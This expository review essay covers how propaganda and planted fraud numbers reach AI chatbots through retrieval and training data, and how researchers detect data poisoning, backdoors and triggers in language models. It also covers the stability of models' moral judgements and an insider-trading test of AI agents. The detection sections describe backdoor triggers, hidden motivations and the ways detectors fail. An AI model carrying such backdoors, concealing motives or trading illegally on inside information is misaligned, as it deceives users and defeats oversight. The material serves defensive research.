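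Even a well-known story can have a data void in some languages. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), chatbots repeated the same ten pro-China claims 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% when asked in English. Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their result may be too optimistic for speakers of languages with less reliable news.

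A more basic problem is that NewsGuard measured how often chatbots repeated stories the network had carried, not the network's effect on the chatbots. When NewsGuard repeated its test in May 2025, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated the stories, citing other Russian propaganda outlets. Sadeghi takes this as a sign that blocking individual sites won't solve the problem. It also means some of the answers might have been just as wrong without the Pravda network.

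News reports caused some confusion about whether the false text entered through training or retrieval. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) says the articles had reached the chatbots' training data, but NewsGuard's own summary refers to "retrieved data". The evidence fits retrieval better, because chatbots often linked directly to Pravda articles and the story about the pilot was probably too recent to have been in the pretraining data.

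### Links that make the network easier to find

People who have no wish to help Pravda sites can still make them more visible. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, which are user-written corrections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* found 919 outside sites with pages that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025.

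Even critical coverage may help the network, because search engines often treat links to a page as a sign of its importance, and a link in an article exposing the network can count like any other. Marc Faddoul, director of the non-profit AI Forensics, suggested this to NewsGuard as a possible reason why Claude had begun citing the network more often.

The free version of Claude may now cite Russian state-affiliated media more often than it used to, but the apparent increase could be chance. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 15% of answers to ordinary prompts and cited such media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts. But the 15% is 3 answers out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, a range that includes the earlier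 4%.

One of the three answers also shows why a link is poor evidence of where a claim came from. Claude said that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It cited a Pravda site and an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, but the RT article reported 45 deaths, which was accurate at the time. A count of citations would include both sources, although only the Pravda site could have supplied the false number.

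A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), was more reassuring. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

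Search tests can't determine whether the network's articles have also affected the weights. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for evidence in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

A Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion pages, so even if one release held all 40,000 articles, they would be only 0.002% of it. If the articles passed Olmo 3's rule-based filters and deduplication at the average rate, about 1,500 would remain. Fluent news articles may pass these steps at a higher rate, but a blocklist could remove them all.

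DFRLab says LLM training data "has already been compromised", and cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. But that backdoor only produced gibberish, so the figure doesn't apply to false claims about a war that many other sources cover.

To check whether propaganda had reached a model's weights, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without assistant training, and let the model continue. This couldn't work for most Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab therefore tested older material:

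| Material | In Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article making false claims about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
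| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release about the Iraq War | Readable page | Almost word for word |

Glassbridge's articles, like most online advertisements, are missing because Common Crawl doesn't run the code that loads them. The Doppelgänger result shows that a model may be unable to recite any of a campaign's content even when thousands of its pages have been archived.

If a model can recite an article, that is good evidence that it was trained on the text, though the copy may not have come from Common Crawl. Recitation is weak evidence of how the model will answer questions. A model can memorise both a false article and its rebuttal, and later training may teach it to prefer the rebuttal when answering questions. Text that a model can't recite may still have made it slightly more likely to produce a false claim. DFRLab didn't compare answers from models trained with and without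 the propaganda, so its prediction that Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes beyond its evidence.

### Press releases and false support numbers

Commercial text can enter a model the same way. Glassbridge sites also carry press releases for paying customers, and these load as ordinary text. DFRLab got Llama to reproduce telephone numbers and addresses from releases connected with the network's public relations firms. The details may well have been accurate, but the result shows that text a company pays to publish can end up in a model's weights, even if nobody intended it to.

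Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a study in which three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, detected active fraud campaigns against 374 brands, including airlines, travel sites and banks. Thousands of new posts a day put false customer-service numbers on social networks and on government and university websites. People who call these numbers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official price. Archived copies of a post can keep supplying the number after the site removes it.

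The figure of 374 is a count of targets, so it doesn't show how often chatbots gave out a false support number. There seems to be good evidence that some did. According to Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape separately reported planted support numbers in answers from Perplexity and in Google's AI summaries.

Google told the Israeli researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because it couldn't reproduce the findings, saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. But failing to reproduce an answer in a few tries is weak evidence that the problem is rare. If a chatbot gave a false number in 5% of answers, someone who asked five times would have a 77% chance of never seeing it. If the chatbot were asked a million times, it would give the false number about 50,000 times.

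The source of a chatbot's answer is easier to establish here than in the Pravda case. A fraudster's telephone number should appear beside an airline's name only in planted posts and copies of them, so a chatbot that gives the number almost certainly got it from one of those. A story about Ukraine, by contrast, may have reached the chatbot through any of dozens of outlets.

### What would establish cause

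Guerra and colleagues solved this problem in their data-void experiment by inventing claims that nobody else had written about. Researchers can't do that with real propaganda, but they could record a chatbot's answers before and after a story appears and compare them with answers on matched topics, which are similarly obscure but have no planted text. The estimated effect is

effect = (planted topics after − planted topics before) − (matched topics after − matched topics before)

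Suppose false answers rise from 4% to 15% on the planted topics and from 4% to 10% on the matched topics. The planted text then accounts for 5 of the 11 percentage points. The other 6 come from something that affected both groups, such as chatbots declining fewer questions. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues had such a comparison. To make one, researchers would have to save answers regularly on many topics, because they can't know in advance which ones a campaign will choose.

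A developer could isolate the effect on search more directly by asking the same questions with and without the network's pages in the results. If the answer stays wrong without them, other sources are enough to produce the error. The developer should keep the other search results and the model version fixed, and repeat each question enough times to distinguish a real difference from ordinary variation.

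To test whether the network's articles affected a model's weights, researchers need the training data. They could count the articles that remain after filtering, including translations and copies on other sites, then train two otherwise identical models, one with those articles and one without. They should compare the models after both have been fully trained into assistants, since later training may remove the difference. Researchers can count the articles in Olmo 3's public data, but its web pages end in 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to archive the network in large numbers. A useful test would need an open model trained on later snapshots.

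## Detecting pollution in training data and trained models

A developer checking for pollution in general often doesn't know what the polluted text says or whether there is any, unlike someone counting Pravda articles in a training set, who knows what to look for. Detection methods differ mainly in what a developer must have to use them.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
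| Data screening | The training text | Suspicious documents |
| Attribution | The training text, the model and a known bad output | Training examples ranked by their influence on that output |
| Model comparison | The model and an earlier version of it | A score or a list of words that describes the change |
| Reading activations | The model's weights and some inputs | Signs of a trait, a trigger or unstated reasoning |
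| Trigger search | The model, usually with its weights | Inputs that may switch its behaviour |

### Screening the text

The simplest check is to run a classifier or a language model over every example and remove whatever it flags. This works well when the pollution is openly harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) screened fine-tuning data with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and with GPT-4o instructed to score harm. Both flagged 76–99% of the examples in sets of bad medical and financial advice.

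The screens did much worse on false statements about harmless subjects. The team chose 12 facts from the news for which the model Qwen3.6-27B clearly preferred the true version, and generated two sets of false answers about each. For one set, the team instructed the model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. For the other, the instructions described a world in which the false version was true. The team deleted these instructions before training, so only the questions and answers remained. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any set, and GPT-4o at most 1.2%.

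Training on the false answers still made Qwen give more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the first set had a stronger effect than the second for 11 of the 12 facts. A simple classifier that counts words could tell the two sets apart, but only by their wording, and the wording didn't show which set was worse.

A screen for harmful content isn't designed to flag false claims about the news. It would probably also miss the claim that the herbal capsule is safe with blood thinners, unless it could check the claim against medical facts. Alber and colleagues used a knowledge graph to check a model's answers this way. But few subjects have such a database, and the databases that exist won't include a new product.

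### Base rates

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when pollution is rare. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are polluted, and a detector catches 99% of polluted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It flags about 248 polluted documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is polluted.

In general, if π is the share of documents that are polluted, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean documents that it wrongly flags, then

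share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

For half of the flags in this example to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 400,000. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for detectors that look for planted documents in search collections.

Checking each flagged document for one minute would take one person about ten months of full-time work. On the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after removing duplicates, the same detector would raise 9.7 million false alarms, far too many for people to read.

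A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, leaving about 245 polluted documents and 100 clean ones. But two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

A developer could also delete every flagged document without reading it. This would remove only 0.1% of the clean text and leave two or three polluted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. For a developer who only wants a clean training set, false alarms are therefore a smaller problem than the low catch rate for ordinary false statements. But the wrongly flagged documents may come mostly from one dialect or subject, as they often do with toxicity filters, and the developer would not learn whether anyone had planted documents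 deliberately.

### Tracing an output back to its examples

Attribution starts from a bad output and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. It applies the parameter-shift formula in reverse. Let f measure the bad output, for example as the log-probability of a false answer, and let u be the slope of f with respect to the model's parameters. If g_i is the slope of the loss on example i and N is the number of examples, removing that example and retraining would change f by about

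Δf ≈ (1/N) uᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

The examples whose removal would lower f the most are the main suspects.

Suppose the model that learned a single drug dose was trained on 999 documents that give 10 mg and one that gives 100 mg, so the learned dose is 10.09 mg. If f is the dose itself, u and H are both 1. For the false document, g_i is 10.09 − 100, or −89.91, so removing it would lower the dose by about 0.09 mg, which is the whole error. Removing a correct document would raise the dose by 0.00009 mg. The false document's effect is about 1,000 times larger, so it ranks first on the list.

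Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 documents are false, which makes the learned dose 19 mg. The false documents still rank first, but removing any one of them lowers the dose by only 0.08 mg, out of an error of 9 mg. Someone who deleted the top-ranked document and tested the model again would see almost no improvement. Deleting one copy of a claim that many bloggers have copied would likewise change little.

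For a language model, the calculation is only approximate. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. The formula also assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, which is normally untrue.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the usual way to test an attribution method. The researchers mixed a few examples meant to cause a specific fault (harmful answers, a backdoor or false knowledge) into a large set of harmless ones. They then trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the mixture and checked whether the method ranked the planted examples highest. They had to plant examples because nobody knows which parts of a real dataset cause a model's behaviour. A method that does well in such tests can therefore still be hard to trust on real data, where the cause may be thousands of slightly slanted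 pages.

Attribution also can't begin until someone has noticed a bad output. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left it out of their comparison because a model that hasn't been trained on the data yet has no resulting fault to trace.

Outsiders usually lack the training text, so they can't use attribution. They can still test whether it included a particular text. Researchers also call this contamination detection, though the text may be accurate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, measured how well one such test recognised book excerpts from a model's training data. The AUROC, the probability that the test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, was 0.936 for a base model and 0.888 for its post-trained version. Chance is 0.5. At a threshold that wrongly flagged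 5% of the outside texts, the test recognised 68.2% of training texts for the base model and 53.6% for the post-trained one. Post-training therefore makes the test less reliable for the models people use.

### When an example's effect depends on the others

Screening and attribution both score each example separately. This can fail when the effect depends on a combination of examples, as when training on old bird names gave GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona. A hundred accurate articles about a product's benefits can also mislead a model if nobody wrote about the product's risks.

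The experiments by Clarke and colleagues, in which clean examples strengthened a backdoor, are an even harder case for attribution methods. In their regression model, 80 clean examples raised the weight on the trigger from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing all 80 lowers the weight by 0.8, but removing only one lowers it from 0.900 to 0.899. An attribution method that estimated the effect of removing each example alone and added up the results would get a total of 0.09, missing almost nine-tenths of the effect.

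Each clean example has the same effect as the other 79, so adding or removing one hardly matters. Screening cannot find them either, because nothing is wrong with them.

A developer can test whole mixtures by training a small model on the complete dataset, then training others with one source left out each time. If an effect depends on two sources together, each pair needs its own training run, and 50 sources make 1,225 pairs. A small model may also fail to show an effect that appears in a large one.

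### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When someone has fine-tuned a public model, an auditor can compare the result with the original, even without the training data. The two models share most of what they learned, so the difference between them is much easier to study than a whole model.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of finding what fine-tuning changed in a model, using the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and finds the directions that changed most. Another runs ordinary text through both models and averages the difference in their activations. A third looks for the words whose probability fine-tuning raised most often.

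A direction inside a model is only a list of numbers, so the first two methods need a way to turn it into words. The researchers used a matrix J that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's final layer, averaged over ordinary text. If x is the direction and W the model's output table, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are roughly

scores = W J x

If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top of its list. The best version of the weight comparison ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 test cases.

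This score measures how informative the lists are, but it doesn't show that the method works as a detector, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to read the lists and decide whether anything looked odd. Every method also failed on at least one backdoor or on a variant designed to defeat it. For instance, comparisons on ordinary text can succeed only if the backdoor leaves some trace there.

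Fine-tuning always changes a model, so a change alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. To distinguish backdoors from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like backdoor detections also appeared in the controls. In one, a method ranked the trigger very high even though the trigger did nothing in the control model. The method had detected that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to the trigger words, and an auditor would still have to check whether those words switched on any behaviour.

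All of these comparisons assume that the earlier version is clean. If pollution entered during pretraining, both versions contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

### Contamination at 1% of the fine-tuning data

Activations can reveal a change before it is visible in a model's answers. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, fine-tuned small models on medical advice, of which between 1% and 20% was harmful. CANARY runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to discard features that mostly track writing style, and measures what remains:

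S = |filtered difference|²

A developer compares the average of S with its value for fine-tuned models known to be clean.

CANARY separated contaminated from clean versions of a half-billion-parameter model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.000) when only 1% of the training data was harmful. A test based on the model's answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%, even though it exaggerated the differences between the two versions to bring out rare behaviour. CANARY did not flag models fine-tuned on harmless data in a different style or on random tokens.

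The gap between 1% and 7.5% may be partly due to the small size of the output test. It seems to have used 30 prompts, and finding no harmful answers in 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. A larger test might have detected the problem earlier.

The separation between contaminated and clean models also barely grew with the amount of harmful data, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. If S measured how much harmful data the model had learned from, twenty times as much should have made a larger difference. CANARY may be responding to something else that the contaminated training runs had in common.

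The results for other models were weaker. In tests on four model families at 5% contamination, three reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82 because its scores varied much more even after clean training. None of the models had more than about 2 billion parameters.

Parekh sets the alarm threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, which should wrongly flag up to 2.5% of clean models. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 were contaminated, an auditor would see up to about 25 false alarms for each real case. That is still manageable, because examining 26 models is much easier than reading 100,000 documents.

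A share of 1% is realistic for fine-tuning, where it may be 100 examples out of 10,000, but it would be enormous in pretraining. For a model trained on as much text as Olmo 3, it would be 59 billion tokens. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its text, a share about 6,000 times smaller. Pretraining also starts from random weights, so there is no clean earlier model to compare against. A developer could compare two versions saved at different points in the same run, but the clean text processed in between would change the activations far more than 250 documents would.

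### Directions for character traits

Activations can also help with screening data before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. To find one, researchers have the model produce answers with and without the trait and subtract the averages:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

They then run a training set through the model and measure how far the model's activations point along v. A high score suggests that training on this data would strengthen the trait. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular persona. *Concept Influence* combines such vectors with attribution, so that a developer can search for the examples behind a general trait instead of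 a single answer, and reports that the combination is more accurate.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that persona vectors responded to the false news facts that text screens had missed. Both sets of false answers scored higher for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching sets of true answers. The two false sets had about equal scores, although one made the model more misaligned than the other. The vectors seem to have detected that the answers were false, but not how much they would misalign the model.

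In another experiment, the team sorted wrong answers into five levels by how wrong they were. An answer at the lowest level put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level, as did misalignment after training. For maths problems, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. Persona vectors may therefore help rank datasets on the same subject when some are much more wrong than others.

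What separated the two sets of false news facts was how strongly the trained model still represented the true version. The team measured this with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from activations whether the model represents a statement as true:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated text

Among the models told to assert the falsehood, surviving belief correlated closely with misalignment on one set of questions (r = 0.96, excluding an outlier about Pluto). This suggests that it is useful to check a model's activations after updating its knowledge, because they can still favour the old fact even when the model states the new one in every answer. But the evidence covers only 12 facts and one training method, and the check can't be used to screen data before training because it requires a trained model.

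Persona vectors also detect only traits that someone has thought to look for, and some traits are hard to extract. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS refused to produce examples of "evil" answers, so there were none to average into a vector. The researchers instead extracted the vector from a less restricted copy of the model and found that it also worked in the original.

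### Reading triggers and reasoning from activations

An auditor who already has a hypothesis about a backdoor can learn a lot from the model's activations. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple probes detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, in some cases without any examples of the trigger.

A feature inside a model can reveal a backdoor's trigger without causing the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but many of those features didn't control the switch, so blocking them would leave the backdoor in place. Removing other features, later in the model's computation, did suppress the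 switch.

An auditor can also miss a trigger by looking for the wrong sign. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, nine tokens of Latin that make the model continue in French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the activations as English through most of the later layers. The trigger's signal travelled in a direction that those probes don't measure, so an auditor watching for early signs of French would have found none.

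Newer tools translate activations into sentences, so an auditor doesn't need to choose a trait or feature in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

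Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The autoencoders' descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

Anthropic also tested the new tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. Most attempts with the tool still failed, even though the model's fault was unusually conspicuous.

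The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that don't appear in the text the model was reading. An auditor can catch these errors by checking the text, but has no such check for a false description of the model's reasoning. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly rewards truth. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which is too many for monitoring a whole training run.

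Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now puts more effort into catching misaligned behaviour and finding its causes, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team doesn't yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Searching for a trigger

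Trigger search tries to find an input that switches a model's behaviour. Testing every possible input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second. Search methods therefore need information from the model to guide them. Many older methods adjust an input until it produces a particular output, which works only if the auditor already knows or can guess what the backdoor does.

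*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the output in advance. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a less predictable backdoor, which made them write insecure code.

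Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 20%. Even if the rate were 1%, an auditor who scanned 1,000 models, one of them backdoored, would probably find the backdoored one but would also get about ten false alarms.

When a scanner returns a trigger that works, an auditor can easily rule out a false alarm by trying it, but often the search only finds prompts that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it returned prompts about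 playing an archaic character. An auditor could start a closer search from these results, but one who only tried the suggested prompts would conclude that both models were clean.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to a topic, or to any mention of events after the model's training data ends. They also cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can escape every practical detector, so a scan that finds nothing can't prove that a model has no backdoors.

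A developer can sometimes remove a backdoor without its trigger. In some tests, researchers weakened backdoors without using their triggers by training the model to behave well while disturbing its activations. A trigger search can't find pollution that works without a trigger, such as the claim that the herbal capsule is safe.

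## How stable models' value judgements are when inputs change

Researchers use probes and trigger searches to look for pollution inside a model, but someone who can only use a chatbot can still examine its judgements. The weight an assistant gives to patients' safety, for example, should stay the same when a question contains a typing error or mentions the weather. A model has value consistency if it gives the same weight to the same considerations when only irrelevant features of the input change.

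In the standard test, researchers ask a model for a judgement, change something that should not matter, ask again, and count how often the judgement reverses.

### The noise floor

Some reversals would have happened anyway, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The noise floor is the reversal rate when nothing changes. If a model gives answer i with probability p(i), two runs both give that answer with probability p(i)². Adding this up over all the answers gives the chance that the runs agree, so they disagree with probability

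1 − Σ p(i)²

If a model splits 80/20 between two verdicts, its answers will differ in 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 32% of pairs of runs with the same wording. If the verdict then reverses in 35% of pairs when the question is reworded, the rewording has probably had very little effect. For a model that splits 99/1, only 2% of pairs would differ without rewording, so a 35% reversal rate would indicate a large effect.

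The floor also depends on what counts as the original answer. Researchers often run the unchanged question three times and take the most common answer. For the 80/20 model, a new run differs from that answer 26% of the time instead of 32%, so the floor and the reversal rate are comparable only if the original answer is chosen the same way for both.

Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks words) to zero should remove this noise but often doesn't. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare the quality of other models' answers, ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Pairs of runs disagreed as little as 0.13% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5–10% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they disagreed about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on comparisons where its verdict ever changed.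 A noise floor averaged over all comparisons can therefore be much too low for close calls, such as many moral dilemmas.

### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

On Reddit's forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 of these posts and had one model write nearly 30,000 altered versions. Four other models, all from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B), decided whether to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one.

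| What changed | Reversed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message, where developers set general behaviour | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

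The last three rows come from 100 unaltered posts.

Trivial edits probably reversed a few verdicts, although they seem to have no effect beyond noise. The comparison overstates the noise a little because, with two possible verdicts, three runs fail to be unanimous 1.5 to 3 times as often as a single new run differs from the majority verdict of the three. The comparable noise rate is therefore roughly 3–6%.

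The point-of-view changes reversed verdicts at rates well above any plausible floor, though some of the changes may be relevant to the verdict. One version told the story in the third person and reversed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary, so the narrator asked "Am I at fault?", and it reversed 21.3%. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of these reversals may be sensible answers to a slightly different question. The persuasive remarks can also be relevant. If most of the narrator's friends say the narrator overreacted, that is some evidence about what happened.

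Part of the 55% comes from how the answers were scored. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample by hand agreed on only 66% of it. But sorting errors can't easily explain why the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the prompt didn't ask for a verdict.

Reversals were most common when the original verdict blamed no one or everyone, and least common when it blamed the other person. Posts that got mixed verdicts from repeated runs were also more likely to get a different verdict after an edit. Reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, still reversed 19.4% of verdicts when the format of the request changed.

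### A bad smell before the dilemma

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took their idea from psychology experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them ahead of moral questions. They tested the stories on three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and on GPT-4.1, all released in 2024 or 2025.

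They measured the probability that a model gave to each answer instead of counting reversals, and this removed most of the sampling noise. In scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, adding an unpleasant story to the prompt lowered Llama's probability of choosing that option by an average of 29.7 percentage points. Compared with neutral stories, though, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by no more than 9 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from adding any story at all.

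Mood mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. After an unpleasant story, Gemma's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 48 points higher than with no story and 53 points higher than with a neutral one. The effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, which grew in two of the small models.

The probability of an answer can shift without reversing the model's judgement. If it falls from 95% to 65%, the answer is still the most likely one, and a test that recorded only the model's top choice would show no change.

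### Reasons that stay the same

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used the same stories with newer models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They generated 1,000 moral cases and added five kinds of noise: pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories, irrelevant details, and unrelated chat histories. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise.

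To compare two lists, the researchers converted each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, found its closest match in the other list, and averaged the similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. Under several kinds of noise, a much weaker model with half a billion parameters scored close to the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failures.

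Beating the score for unrelated cases is a fairly easy test. A stricter test would compare the result with the score between two sets of answers to the same clean case, the equivalent of the noise floor. An average can also hide an important omission. If nine features match at 0.87 and the tenth, a risk of bleeding, has no better match than 0.60, the average is still 0.84. Kilov and colleagues point out that generic answers would also score as stable. A list of reasons also doesn't show how much weight each one carries, so a model could mention both safety and convenience every time while changing which of them decides the case.

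### Values inferred from clinical decisions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated such weights from choices. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and labelled how each option affects four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. If Δ_v is how much better the first option does on value v, and w_v is the weight a model gives that value, then

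log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ w_v Δ_v

Suppose the first option is two steps better at avoiding harm and one step worse for autonomy, and the weights are 0.5 for avoiding harm and 1.2 for autonomy. The log-odds are 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the model chooses that option about 45% of the time. The researchers inferred the weights from the choices.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each of the 50 cases ten times in January 2026. Eleven of them gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The 25 American physicians who took the same test were far more divided, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes.

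The team then reworded the sentences that carried the moral conflict, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and tested GPT-5.2 and two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions reversed, compared with a noise floor of 3%. When the rewrite reversed the meaning, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, 23% of decisions reversed. The rest stayed the same, perhaps because other considerations in the case favoured the same option. This second test is useful because a model that ignored the patient entirely would pass any test of rewording.

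The decisions are more certain than the values inferred from them. When physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only 2.

### Insider trading in 27,000 trials

An agent's actions can be tested in the same way as its opinions. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, repeated a published experiment in which an AI agent that trades stocks can trade illegally on inside information. They changed the formatting, the wording, and the names of the company, manager, stock and tools, but kept the decision the same. They tested seven models, released between late 2024 and August 2025, 300 times on each version.

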